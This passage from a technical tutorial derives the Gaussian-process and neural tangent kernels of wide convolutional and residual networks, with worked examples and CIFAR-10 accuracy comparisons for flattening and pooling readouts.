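With a filter of size 1, A changes nothing, so the rule is the dense rule applied to each pair of pixels. Golikov and colleagues write the last term with separate sums over r and r′, but every summand with r ≠ r′ is zero because the filter weights are independent.

A nonlinearity acts on each entry of the tables as before.

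Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* that the outputs become a Gaussian process as the channel counts of all hidden layers grow together, at any relative rates. Their proof covers every nonlinearity whose slope grows at most exponentially, including the ReLU. They also let the weights at different offsets r have different variances, which turns A into a weighted average. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues derived an equivalent kernel at about the same time.

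### Two hidden layers, row by row

Novak and colleagues illustrate the rules in *Neural Tangents* with a one-dimensional network that has two convolutional layers, each followed by a nonlinearity, and a dense readout with ten outputs. It has weight variance 1 and no biases. In the table, a tilde marks the kernels of pre-activations, and Tr is the trace of K divided by d, which is the average of the d same-pixel entries K_ss.

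| Layer | Network | K | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | y⁰ = x | K⁰ = xx′ᵀ | Θ⁰ = 0 |
| First convolution | z⁰ = Conv(y⁰) | K̃⁰ = A(K⁰) | Θ̃⁰ = K̃⁰ + A(Θ⁰) |
| First nonlinearity | y¹ = φ(z⁰) | K¹ = T(K̃⁰) | Θ¹ = Ṫ(K̃⁰) · Θ̃⁰ |
| Second convolution | z¹ = Conv(y¹) | K̃¹ = A(K¹) | Θ̃¹ = K̃¹ + A(Θ¹) |
| Second nonlinearity | y² = φ(z¹) | K² = T(K̃¹) | Θ² = Ṫ(K̃¹) · Θ̃¹ |
| Readout | z² = Dense(Flatten(y²)) | K̃² = Tr(K²) | Θ̃² = K̃² + Tr(Θ²) |

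The input row contains the product of every pixel of x with every pixel of x′. After the first convolution, the entry for s and s′ is the inner product of the patch centred on s in x and the patch centred on s′ in x′, divided by q. Θ̃⁰ equals K̃⁰ because Θ⁰ is zero and the first filters are the only weights so far.

The first nonlinearity changes each entry separately. T turns the similarity of two patches into the similarity of their activations, and Ṫ multiplies the tangent kernel by the average product of slopes. The second convolution then averages these similarities over q pairs of neighbouring patches, so each entry of K̃¹ compares windows of 2q − 1 input pixels. The second layer's filters contribute K̃¹ to Θ̃¹, and the first layer's filters contribute A(Θ¹).

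The second nonlinearity applies the same step as the first. Each pair of images still has a d × d table, which the readout reduces to one number.

### The flatten rule

Flattening lists the values of all n channels at all d pixels as one long vector of nd units. The dense readout then has a separate weight for every channel at every pixel. For this readout, the law of large numbers gives the covariance of the outputs, apart from σ_w² and σ_b², as the average product of activations over the nd units:

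(1/(nd)) Σ_s Σ_j a_js(x) a_js(x′) → (1/d) Σ_s K_ss(x, x′).

Products between different pixels do not appear because their readout weights are independent. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) also attributes the missing terms to the lack of weight sharing in the last layer.

Flattening has no weights of its own, so it only rearranges the gradients, as it rearranges the activations. The readout needs the inner product of gradients averaged over the same nd units, and this is (1/d) Σ_s Θ_ss(x, x′). The rule for flattening is therefore

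K → Tr(K),  Θ → Tr(Θ).

The dense rule then adds the readout's contribution, Tr(K), to the tangent kernel, which gives the last row of the table. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, state the rule in this form, as the mean of the trace for both kernels.

The summary table of translation rules in *Neural Tangents* gives a different rule for flattening, with the new Θ equal to Tr(K + Θ), and its entries for average pooling also contain K + Θ. The added K already accounts for the dense readout, so anyone who applies the printed rule and then the dense rule counts K twice. The recursion of Arora and colleagues also adds K before taking the trace, but its result is correct because the trace is the final step.

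### An input and its shifted copy

This example uses images of four pixels on a ring, a filter of size 3 and one convolutional layer of ReLU units. The first input is x = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the second, x′ = (0, 1, 0, 0), is the same image shifted by one pixel. The windows around pixels 4, 1 and 2 contain the nonzero pixel of x, so z has variance 1/3 at these pixels and 0 at pixel 3. For x′, the variance is 1/3 at pixels 1, 2 and 3 and 0 at pixel 4.

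Two patches match exactly if the bright pixel has the same place in both. This happens for the pixel pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 1), where K̃ is 1/3. All other entries of K̃(x, x′) are zero. The ReLU changes a zero entry between two pixels of variance 1/3 into 1/3 · T(0) = 1/(3π) = 0.106, and the table becomes

| | x′, pixel 1 | x′, pixel 2 | x′, pixel 3 | x′, pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, pixel 1 | 0.106 | 0.333 | 0.106 | 0 |
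| x, pixel 2 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.333 | 0 |
| x, pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x, pixel 4 | 0.333 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0 |

The three large entries arise because x′ is a shifted copy of x, but none lies on the diagonal. Flattening averages only the diagonal, so K(x, x′) = (0.106 + 0.106)/4 = 0.053. For x paired with itself, the diagonal contains 1/3 three times, so K(x, x) = 0.25. The normalized similarity is 0.053/0.25 = 0.212.

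The tangent kernel has a second term, which comes from the filters. For x and x′ this term is zero, because the same-pixel entries of Θ̃ = K̃ are zero before the ReLU and Ṫ only multiplies them. For x paired with itself it is 0.25. So Θ(x, x′) = 0.053 and Θ(x, x) = 0.5, and the normalized similarity is 0.106. Counting K twice would give 0.106/0.75 = 0.141.

If f(x) = 2 is the only observation, regression with K predicts 0.42 at the shifted copy and regression with Θ predicts 0.21. In a dense network with one hidden layer, x and x′ have the same normalized similarities as any two inputs at a right angle, 0.318 and 0.159. An image and its shifted copy are therefore less similar under the flattened convolutional network than under the dense one. On a ring of six or more pixels, a shift by two halves both of the convolutional network's similarities, and a shift by three makes them zero. Average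 pooling uses the whole table, so it would also count the large entries.

A second convolutional layer brings the two inputs closer together. The next table lists the same-pixel entries for x and x′ at each stage of the two-layer network.

| After | K at pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Θ at pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First ReLU | 0.106, 0.106, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
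| Second convolution | 0.071, 0.071, 0.035, 0.035 | 0.071, 0.071, 0.035, 0.035 |
| Second ReLU | 0.125, 0.125, 0.089, 0.089 | 0.041, 0.041, 0.019, 0.019 |
| Readout | 0.107 | 0.138 |

For x paired with itself, the readout gives K = 0.25 and Θ = 0.75, so the similarities are 0.429 and 0.183. These are still below the 0.494 and 0.229 for a dense network with two hidden layers.

### Same-pixel entries are enough

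The two-layer calculation never used an off-diagonal entry. After a convolution, K_ss is the average of the incoming entries K_(s+r, s+r), which are also same-pixel entries. A nonlinearity needs only K_ss(x, x), K_ss(x, x′) and K_ss(x′, x′) to compute the new K_ss(x, x′). The same is true of Θ, because its rule uses the same A and multiplies entry by entry. If the readout flattens, one can therefore drop the off-diagonal entries from the start.

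For m images, this reduces the time and memory per layer from the order of m²d² to the order of m²d. In CIFAR-10, d is 32 · 32 = 1,024, so each pair of images needs 1,024 numbers per layer instead of about a million. Golikov and colleagues compare these costs with the m³ steps needed to solve the regression equations. With 50,000 training images, computing full tables would take longer than solving the equations, because d² is larger than m. With only same-pixel entries, solving the equations usually still takes longer than computing the tables.

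A readout from one chosen pixel takes just as little computation, since it needs only that pixel's same-pixel entry. Novak and colleagues tested this readout in their 2018 paper, using 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10. Reading the centre pixel gave lower accuracy than flattening, and they suspect overfitting to features near the centre. The gap narrowed as the networks became deeper.

### Networks that share no weights between positions

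A locally connected network has the same windows as a convolutional network but separate filters at every pixel. It therefore lacks equivariance, the property that shifting the input shifts the activations by the same amount. Novak and colleagues showed that the two networks still have the same Gaussian process in the limit when there is no pooling.

Using a separate filter at each pixel changes only the entries of K between different pixels. In a locally connected network, z_is(x) and z_is′(x′) are computed with independent weights when s ≠ s′, so their covariance is zero. When s = s′, both images use the same weights, and the covariance is the same average over the window as in a convolutional network. The same-pixel entries of K are therefore the same for both networks at every layer, and the flattened readout uses only these entries. In the example, x and x′ would have similarity 0.212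 with or without shared filters.

The same argument works for the tangent kernel. A filter's own contribution to Θ̃_ss is A(K)_ss in both networks, and the earlier layers contribute A(Θ)_ss in both. A shared weight receives gradients from every pixel, so the inner product of two such gradients contains a term for each pair of pixels s and s′. Each term includes the product of the output's derivatives with respect to z_is and z_is′. With a flattened readout, these derivatives depend on different readout weights when s ≠ s′, so their product averages to zero. Since K and Θ are the same for both networks, so are all the training formulas from the previous section, and in the infinite-width limit weight sharing benefits neither Bayesian inference nor gradient descent.

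Novak and colleagues found that the empirical kernels of finite networks converge more slowly when the filters are shared, because the network has fewer independent weights to average over.

They also state that a locally connected network with average pooling has the same kernel as the flattened convolutional network, up to scale. This is true for odd nonlinearities such as erf, whose activations have mean zero, but not for ReLU. ReLU activations have a positive mean, so the average product of activations at different pixels is positive even when the pre-activations are independent. With pooling after the ReLU, the locally connected network in the example has K(x, x′)/K(x, x) = 0.583 instead of 0.212.

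Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, tested whether wide trained networks use equivariance. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then shifted or cropped the test images by increasing amounts. A flattened convolutional network with 512 channels lost accuracy as fast as a dense network. A 128-channel version trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lost accuracy much more slowly.

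### Locality and depth

Without any benefit from shared weights, the flattened kernel can differ from the dense kernel only through its local windows. With one convolutional layer the effect is easy to describe. Let x_[s] be the patch of q pixels around pixel s, divided by √q. Then

Θ(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ_s Θ_dense(x_[s], x′_[s]),

where Θ_dense is the tangent kernel of a dense network with one hidden layer, and the same formula holds for K. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses relations of this kind between dense, local and convolutional networks to study regression in the lazy regime. Regression with this kernel returns a sum of d functions, each depending on a single patch. It cannot represent the product of two pixels that never lie in the same window.

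The window grows with depth and is L(q − 1) + 1 pixels wide after L layers. With 3 × 3 filters, the opposite edges of a CIFAR-10 photograph first share a window after 16 layers. Novak and colleagues found that flattened convolutional kernels usually predicted better than dense ones, but could miss interactions between distant pixels when the network was shallow.

Depth also weakens the advantage of local windows. A keeps the average of the same-pixel entries and shrinks the differences between them. For q = 3, it multiplies a pattern that completes k waves around the ring by (1 + 2cos(2πk/d))/3. In the example with d = 4, the second convolution reduced the deviations from the average to a third, from 0.053 to 0.018. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz show that these differences decay exponentially faster than the main component of the kernel. At large depth, the flattened tangent kernel therefore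 has essentially the same spectrum as the dense one, and the advantage disappears.

Arora and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 accuracy at several depths, for regression with the flattened tangent kernel and for trained networks with 1,024 channels. They used no data augmentation or weight decay. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and the number of layers includes the dense readout.

| Layers | Kernel regression with Θ | Trained network |
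|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.47 | 59.97 |
| 4 | 65.52 | 60.20 |
| 6 | 66.03 | 64.11 |
| 11 | 65.90 | 69.48 |
| 21 | 64.09 | 75.57 |

The kernel does best with six layers and then slowly gets worse, while the trained network improves by more than 15 points over the whole range.

### Tuned networks against the Gaussian process

Novak and colleagues had found a similar gap between trained networks and the Gaussian process with kernel K. For each type of model they chose the depth, width, variances and training settings that did best on validation data. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The first column of results includes only models that fit every training image, and the second also includes models whose training stopped before that point.

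| Model | Fits all training images | May underfit |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, Gaussian process | 58.94 | – |
| Dense, trained | 54.48 | 55.27 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian process | 67.14 | – |
| Convolutional, trained with a small learning rate | 66.69 | 77.11 |
| Convolutional, erf units, any learning rate | 66.69 | 77.83 |
| Convolutional, ReLU units, large learning rate | 75.24 | 82.36 |

The trained convolutional network is about as accurate as the Gaussian process when it uses a small learning rate and fits the training data perfectly, which is close to the conditions of the theory. A large learning rate with ReLU units adds about 8 points, and allowing the network to underfit adds more. The dense network shows no such gain over the Gaussian process, which is more accurate under both conditions.

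Lee and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of the training choices in flattened networks with eight layers and 512 channels. Plain training with a small learning rate reached 60.73% accuracy, below the 66.78% of regression with Θ and the 66.69% of regression with K. Adding weight decay alone raised this only to 61.30%. Weight decay with early stopping gave 75.85%, and also using a large learning rate gave 77.47%. In the NTK parameterization, accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of channels.

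Both groups suspect that equivariance causes the gap. In the experiments of Novak and colleagues, dense and locally connected networks, which lack equivariance, did not outperform their Gaussian processes in this way. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 64 linearized convolutional networks, which cannot leave the lazy regime, reached 65.45% accuracy, close to the kernel's. They conjecture that a network can exploit equivariance only far from the kernel regime. The evidence is indirect, because large learning rates, early stopping and small widths change many things at once, and Novak and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate them.

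*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It studies finite Bayesian networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. For dense networks, the main correction multiplies the kernel by a single number, which mainly changes the variance of the predictions. For convolutional networks, the correction depends on the pixels, so it can also change the average prediction substantially.

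## A convolutional network with global average pooling on CIFAR-10

An infinitely wide network with a flattened readout does not benefit from sharing filters. Many image classifiers instead use global average pooling, which averages each channel over all pixels, so the dense readout needs only one weight per channel. This changes only the last step of the kernel calculation, but it raises the best accuracy of tangent kernel regression on CIFAR-10 by about eleven percentage points.

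### The pooling rule

Pooling turns channel j into a single number,

p_j(x) = (1/d) Σ_s a_js(x).

As in any dense layer, the covariance after the readout depends on the average of p_j(x)p_j(x′) over the channels. Multiplying out the two sums gives

(1/n) Σ_j p_j(x)p_j(x′) = (1/d²) Σ_s Σ_s′ (1/n) Σ_j a_js(x)a_js′(x′) → (1/d²) Σ_s Σ_s′ K_ss′(x, x′).

Pooling is linear and has no weights, so the gradient of p_j is the average of the gradients of the d activations. The inner product of two such averages is the average of all the entries Θ_ss′. Both kernels therefore follow the same rule:

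K → (1/d²) Σ_s Σ_s′ K_ss′,  Θ → (1/d²) Σ_s Σ_s′ Θ_ss′.

The dense rule then adds the readout's own contribution, the pooled K, to the pooled Θ.

Novak and colleagues (2018) treat pooling as one case of a weighted sum over pixels. If pixel s has the fixed weight h_s, K after the sum is Σ_s Σ_s′ h_s h_s′ K_ss′. Equal weights of 1/d give global average pooling, and a weight of 1 on one pixel gives the readout from that pixel.

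With one convolutional layer, the pooled kernel compares every patch of x with every patch of x′:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/d²) Σ_s Σ_s′ Θ_dense(x_[s], x′_[s′]).

Regression with the flattened kernel can fit a different function of the patch at each pixel, whereas regression with the pooled kernel uses the same function at every pixel and adds up the results.

### The shifted copy again

In the ring example, x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and x′ = (0, 1, 0, 0) pass through one convolutional layer with a filter of size 3 and ReLU units. After the ReLU, the table K(x, x′) contains three entries of 1/3, six of 0.106 and seven of zero. Their average is (1 + 0.637)/16 = 0.102. The table K(x, x) contains the same values in other positions, so its average is also 0.102.

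The filters contribute 1/3 to Θ at the three pixel pairs whose patches match exactly and zero elsewhere, which averages to 1/16 = 0.0625. The readout adds 0.102, so Θ(x, x′) = Θ(x, x) = 0.165. The normalized similarity of x and x′ is now 1 for both kernels, compared with 0.212 for K and 0.106 for Θ after flattening. If f(x) = 2 is the only observation, both kernels predict 2 at the shifted copy, and the variance there is zero under K.

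The same holds for any image and any number of convolutional layers on the ring. Shifting x′ by t pixels moves each entry K_ss′ to position (s, s′ + t). The operation A moves both pixels together, and T and Ṫ act on each entry separately, so all later tables shift in the same way. The average over all pixel pairs does not depend on the positions of the entries, so the shift leaves it unchanged.

A finite network has this property too. Its shared filters give equivariance, and pooling discards the position of the activations, so the output is invariant. Without shared filters, the pooled similarity of x and x′ in the example was only 0.583. Practical networks usually pad the edges of photographs with zeros, so their invariance is only approximate.

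Invariance also discards information. Suppose two images on a ring of eight pixels each have two bright pixels, three apart in one image and four apart in the other. With a filter of size 3, no window contains both bright pixels, so the two images consist of the same eight patches in a different order. With one convolutional layer, the images therefore have a similarity of 1 under the pooled kernels, and regression predicts the same label for both. A second convolutional layer widens the windows enough to tell the images apart.

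### The cost of all pixel pairs

Pooling needs all d² entries of each table, not just the same-pixel ones, so the computation time for m images of P × Q pixels and L layers is of order m²P²Q²L. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images give about 1.75 billion pairs of images for training and prediction. Each pair of images has about a million pixel pairs, so every layer requires about 1.8 · 10¹⁵ entries for K and as many for Θ.

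Novak and colleagues considered this impractical in 2018 and estimated the pooled K by sampling. They drew M random networks with n channels each and averaged the products of their activations. The variance of this estimate falls as 1/(Mn). The method stored about m² + n² + nd numbers instead of m²d². On a subset of 2,000 training images, the sampled kernel was consistently more accurate than the kernels of the other readouts. But accuracy dropped sharply when Mn was close to the rank of the kernel matrix, because this made the matrix badly conditioned.

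A year later, Arora and colleagues computed the pooled kernels exactly. Their algorithm is a dynamic program, which means that it builds each layer's tables from the stored tables of the layer before. For a pair of images x and x′ and ReLU units, it works as follows:

1. Form the table of products between the pixels of x and the pixels of x′, and apply A.
2. Apply the closed formulas for T and Ṫ to every entry, taking the variances from the same-pixel entries of K(x, x) and K(x′, x′).
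3. Multiply Θ by Ṫ entry by entry, add the new K, and apply A to the result and to K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and average the final table over all pixel pairs.

Nearly all of this work applies the same operations to separate entries, which suits graphics processors. The algorithm also saves memory because it never stores the full tables for x with itself and x′ with itself. The two current tables for a pair of CIFAR-10 images take about 8 megabytes in single precision, and the program can discard them after computing the final kernel value.

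Arora and colleagues keep the first and last layers of their pooled networks at their random initial weights. These layers have small weight matrices, so training would change them by a larger proportion than the others, which could change the kernel substantially. In the formula, Θ therefore starts at zero after the first convolution, and the final K drops out. The worked example trains both layers because its network has no others to train.

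### Accuracy with and without pooling

Arora and colleagues compared the pooled tangent kernel with finite networks under the same conditions as the flattened one. They used networks with 1,024 channels and trained them without data augmentation or weight decay. To match the theory, they also left out batch normalization (which rescales activations using statistics of each training batch) and dropout (which switches off random units). They trained on squared error, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the other nine. For the networks, they report the best of three learning rates, averaged over three runs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and layer counts again include the readout.

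| Layers | Pooled kernel Θ | Trained pooled network | Pooled kernel Θ, 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.47 | 63.81 | 49.71 |
| 4 | 75.93 | 80.93 | 51.06 |
| 6 | 76.73 | 83.75 | 51.73 |
| 11 | 77.43 | 82.92 | 51.92 |
| 21 | 77.08 | 83.30 | 52.22 |

At eleven layers with pooling, the kernel reaches 77.43% accuracy and the finite network 82.92%. Without pooling, they reach 65.90% and 69.48%. Pooling improves both by more than eleven points, and the finite network remains ahead by about 5.5 points. With pooling, the kernel is more accurate than the finite network only at three layers, where just one layer is trained because the first and last are fixed.

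The kernels rank in a similar order with only 2,000 training images, and pooling adds 8 to 10 points. Arora and colleagues suggest using such small kernels to choose between architectures before training any network, but they did not test this at scale.

They also sampled pooled kernels for their task of telling aeroplanes from cars. Sampling had cost the flattened kernels about five points, but most of the pooled kernels lost far more. With the empirical kernels of random networks with 128 channels, accuracy stayed close to the 50% of guessing at most depths:

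| Layers | Exact pooled kernel | Sampled pooled kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.05 | 51.10 |
| 4 | 94.50 | 52.85 |
| 6 | 95.25 | 53.98 |
| 11 | 95.40 | 56.55 |
| 21 | 95.70 | 90.65 |

This is likely because ReLU activations are never negative, so every pair of patches adds a positive amount to the pooled kernel. Much of each kernel value is then the same for all pairs of images, and sampling noise can exceed the small differences that separate the classes.

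Novak and colleagues later computed the pooled K exactly, using their software library. For a network with eight layers and ReLU units, Gaussian process regression had a test error of 22.57%, compared with 32.86% for their best Gaussian process without pooling. The corresponding accuracy of 77.43% happens to match that of the best tangent kernel of Arora and colleagues to two decimals. Their best trained network with pooling had an error of 14.85%, but they tuned the trained networks over many settings and evaluated only one pooled Gaussian process.

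### Pooling as data augmentation

People usually train image classifiers with data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. This takes a lot of computation in kernel regression because the kernel matrix grows with the number of images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that global average pooling already has the effect of adding every possible shift.

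Let S_t x be the image x shifted by t pixels on the ring. The entries K_ss′ with s′ − s = t are the same-pixel entries for x and a shifted copy of x′. The average over all pixel pairs is therefore an average over shifts of the flattened kernel:

K_pool(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ_t K_flat(x, S_t x′).

In the example, the flattened K between x and its four shifts is 0.25, 0.053, 0.053 and 0.053, which average 0.102.

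Suppose regression with K_pool on the original images gives image x_i the weight α_i. If we instead use the flattened kernel with all d shifts of every image as training data, and give each shifted copy of x_i the weight α_i/d, then by the formula above the predictions are the same as with the pooled kernel. They fit the targets of all the shifted copies, because the pooled predictions do not change under shifts. If the larger kernel matrix is invertible, no other weights fit the targets, so the two methods agree on every test image. The same argument holds for Θ.

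For CIFAR-10, the equivalent augmented training set would have 1,024 · 50,000 = 51.2 million images, but pooling gives the same predictions with a 50,000 × 50,000 kernel matrix. The proof applies to any group of transformations that leaves the flattened kernel unchanged when applied to both images, including mirror reflection. Averaging a kernel over an image and its mirror image is therefore equivalent to adding mirrored copies to the training set.

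*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) reports a related pattern in finite networks. Large ensembles of ordinary convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation came to agree with networks that have the symmetry built into their layers. They also agreed on images unlike the training data, although the networks' first layers had only four channels.

### Local average pooling

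A full set of shifts produces some unrealistic images, such as a horse whose head leaves the frame on the right and reappears on the left. Li and colleagues therefore limited the shifts to at most c pixels in each direction. In one dimension, this gives an entry K_ss′ a weight proportional to 2c + 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as that number is positive. The calculation uses the same table as global pooling, so it needs no extra computation. Setting c = 0 is equivalent to flattening. The corresponding network has a layer that replaces each activation with the average over a window of 2c + 1 pixels, followed by a flattened readout.

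In the ring example with c = 1, the similarity between x and its shifted copy is 0.816 for K and 0.754 for Θ. Both are between the values for flattening and global pooling.

The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results for eight convolutional layers, in percent. The figures in brackets are for training sets that also include mirrored copies of the images. With c = 32, the method is equivalent to global pooling.

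| Largest shift c | Regression with Θ | Regression with K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.27 (69.87) | 65.54 (69.43) |
| 4 | 77.14 (78.96) | 77.03 (79.30) |
| 8 | 79.25 (81.03) | 79.82 (81.49) |
| 12 | 79.79 (81.28) | 80.64 (82.09) |
| 16 | 79.71 (81.40) | 80.78 (82.20) |
| 24 | 78.16 (79.79) | 78.91 (80.48) |
| 32 | 77.39 (79.13) | 77.85 (79.65) |

A shift of four pixels gives almost as much accuracy as global pooling, and the best values are about two to three points higher. K does slightly better than Θ at its best settings, so an infinitely wide network would not benefit here from training its hidden layers. Picking the highest of these test accuracies slightly overstates the method's performance, but the accuracy changes smoothly with c.

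On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the best shift was only four pixels, with an accuracy of up to 94.07%. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the garments are always centred. Computing all the kernel values took about 1,000 GPU hours per dataset. One pass through the layers gives the results for all depths and all values of c.

They also tested the averaging layer in a trained ten-layer network whose last layer stayed fixed. Pooling still improved accuracy, which contradicts the common explanation that it helps by leaving fewer weights to train in the last layer. A suitable local window did better than global pooling.

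Li and colleagues raised the accuracy further by first passing each image through a layer of random-patch filters, a method from 2011. The filters were 2,048 normalized patches of 5 × 5 pixels cut from the training images. Regression with K on the resulting features reached 88.92% with mirrored copies of the training images, about the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet. The method uses no gradient descent, but its kernel depends on the training data through the filters, unlike the kernels of random networks.

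### Larger kernels and more data

In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues introduced a simpler pooled kernel in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*. It follows a ten-layer network called Myrtle, which pools in stages. Three convolutional layers work at 32 × 32 pixels, three at 16 × 16 and three at 8 × 8, followed by global pooling and a dense readout. Pooling over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels makes the table 16 times smaller, because each block in one image is paired with each block in the other and the 16 entries for each pair are averaged into one. The nine convolutional layers together therefore take about as much computation as 3.2 layers at full resolution.

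In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues report 89.8% accuracy for this kernel with mirrored copies. They say computing such a kernel for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 GPU hours. The Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute, but its error is about 40%, compared with about 10% for the convolutional kernel.

Adlam and colleagues then ran kernel regression on up to five million training images. They split the kernel matrix into blocks of 5,000 × 5,000 entries, which many machines could compute independently. The largest matrix took up about 100 terabytes on disk. They solved the regression equations with conjugate gradients rather than directly. This method repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector and stops when the remaining error is small. Each step takes time proportional to m² for m training images, and transforming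 the equations suitably keeps the number of steps low. In tests on 1.6 million images, four approximations of the matrix that needed less computation all gave larger errors.

To get more data, they expanded the 50,000 training images twentyfold with random crops, reflections and changes of colour or contrast, which multiplies the number of pairs of training images by 400. They also used CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares the results with those of trained networks of the same general type, in percent on the CIFAR-10 test images.

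| Architecture | Kernel, 20-fold augmentation | Kernel, CIFAR-5m images | Trained network with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64.1 | 69.9 (2 million) | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 81.3 | 83.4 (5 million) | 85.6 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 91.2 | 89.1 (1.6 million) | 96.0 |

The 91.2% result was the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method as of March 2023. It came from a tuned version of the Myrtle kernel that replaced the ReLU with the exponential map exp(ρ − 1) and normalized each layer. The corresponding trained network reached 96.0%, making fewer than half as many errors. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes, where the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

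The gap disappeared when the training images were synthetic, with the Myrtle kernel reaching 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test images and a residual network trained on CIFAR-5m reaching 89.0%. For all three architectures, the squared error of kernel regression fell roughly as a power of the number of training images, and it fell fastest for the pooled kernel. Adlam and colleagues therefore expect even more data to improve the kernels considerably.

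The computation needed for pooled kernels grows with the fourth power of the image's side length. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, the kernel's best accuracy was 44.7%, compared with 43.1% and 45.39% for two finite networks trained without augmentation. At 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for full ImageNet, each pair of images would take 2,401 times as much computation as in CIFAR-10.

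Trained networks now score well above these figures on CIFAR-10. Image models pretrained on much larger datasets have exceeded 99% accuracy since about 2020, though the comparison with a kernel fitted to 50,000 images is uneven because these models use outside data.

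## A wide residual network

Every network described so far passes its signal through a single chain of layers. A residual network also has skip connections, each of which adds the input of a small group of layers to the group's output. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design for image recognition in 2016, and it made networks with hundreds of layers practical.

Novak and colleagues' main example in *Neural Tangents* is WRN-28, a wide residual network with 28 convolutional layers. Successive parts of the network have 16k, 32k and 64k channels, where k is the widening factor. As k grows, the network approaches its infinite-width version, WRN-28-∞.

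The network starts with one 3 × 3 convolution, continues with twelve residual blocks in three groups of four, and ends with global average pooling and a dense readout. Each block adds the outputs of two branches. The main branch applies a ReLU, a convolution, another ReLU and another convolution to the block's input, while the shortcut passes the input through unchanged. In the first block of each group the number of channels changes, so the shortcut is a convolution instead. This gives 1 + 24 + 3 = 28 convolutions.

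The second and third groups begin with convolutions of stride 2, which compute an output only at every second pixel in each direction. The kernel tables then keep only the entries whose two pixels both remain, a sixteenth of the total. The only other new operation is the addition at the end of each block.

### The addition rule

Let s_i(x) be the output of the shortcut and m_i(x) that of the main branch, so that the block computes y_i(x) = s_i(x) + m_i(x). Multiplying out gives

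E[y_i(x)y_i(x′)] = E[s_i(x)s_i(x′)] + E[m_i(x)m_i(x′)] + E[s_i(x)m_i(x′)] + E[m_i(x)s_i(x′)].

The main branch ends in a layer with its own weights. If that layer is dense, m_i(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j ω_ij a_j(x), where the ω_ij have mean zero and are independent of both s_i and the activations a_j. The two mixed terms are therefore zero.

The gradients behave the same way. Weights inside the main branch do not affect the shortcut, so they contribute only to the main branch's Θ. Weights before the block affect both branches, but each mixed product of their gradients contains the factors ω_ij, which have random signs, and the sum tends to zero as n grows. Both kernels therefore add:

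| Operation | New K | New Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Copying into several branches | K in each branch | Θ in each branch |
| Adding the branches | Σ_j K_j | Σ_j Θ_j |

The rule holds only if at least one of the two branches ends in a random layer of its own. With more than two branches, at most one may lack such a layer. For example, if both branches are the identity, the block computes z + z = 2z, whose kernels are 4K and 4Θ, but the rule gives 2K and 2Θ.

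The library's code, which Google publishes, raises an error unless every branch has Gaussian values with mean zero. It does not check that the branches are independent, but it prints a warning that advises users to put a layer with weights in every branch. The unchanged shortcuts of WRN-28 have no weights, but the kernel is still correct because the main branch has its own. If both branches were unchanged copies of the input, they would also pass the check, and the library would return half the true kernel.

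### One block on two inputs

For the points p and q, which are 60 degrees apart, we can replace the convolutions with dense layers. If one dense layer comes before the block, the main branch goes through the same steps as a plain network with two hidden layers.

| After | K(p, q) | Θ(p, q) | K(p, p) | Θ(p, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer before the block | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| First ReLU | 0.609 | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
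| First dense layer in the branch | 0.609 | 0.942 | 1 | 2 |
| Second ReLU | 0.684 | 0.668 | 1 | 2 |
| Second dense layer in the branch | 0.684 | 1.351 | 1 | 3 |
| Addition of the shortcut | 1.184 | 1.851 | 2 | 4 |

The normalized similarities of p and q are 1.184/2 = 0.592 for K and 1.851/4 = 0.463 for Θ. Without the shortcut they are 0.684 and 0.450, so the shortcut brings both closer to the original inputs' similarity of 0.5. If f(p) = 2 is the only observation, regression with K predicts 1.18 at q with the shortcut and 1.37 without it, while regression with Θ predicts 0.93 with the shortcut and 0.90 without it.

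If the shortcut is a dense layer, as in the first block of a group, K stays the same, but the shortcut's weights raise Θ(p, q) to 2.351 and Θ(p, p) to 5.

### Skip connections at large depth

Each block doubles K(x, x), so twelve blocks multiply it by 4,096 in the convention for worked examples. This common factor does not affect noise-free regression, so the predictions depend only on the normalized kernels.

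Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, derive both kernels for ReLU networks whose blocks have one nonlinearity each and whose main branch carries a weight α. With filters of size 1, the normalized K changes in each block to

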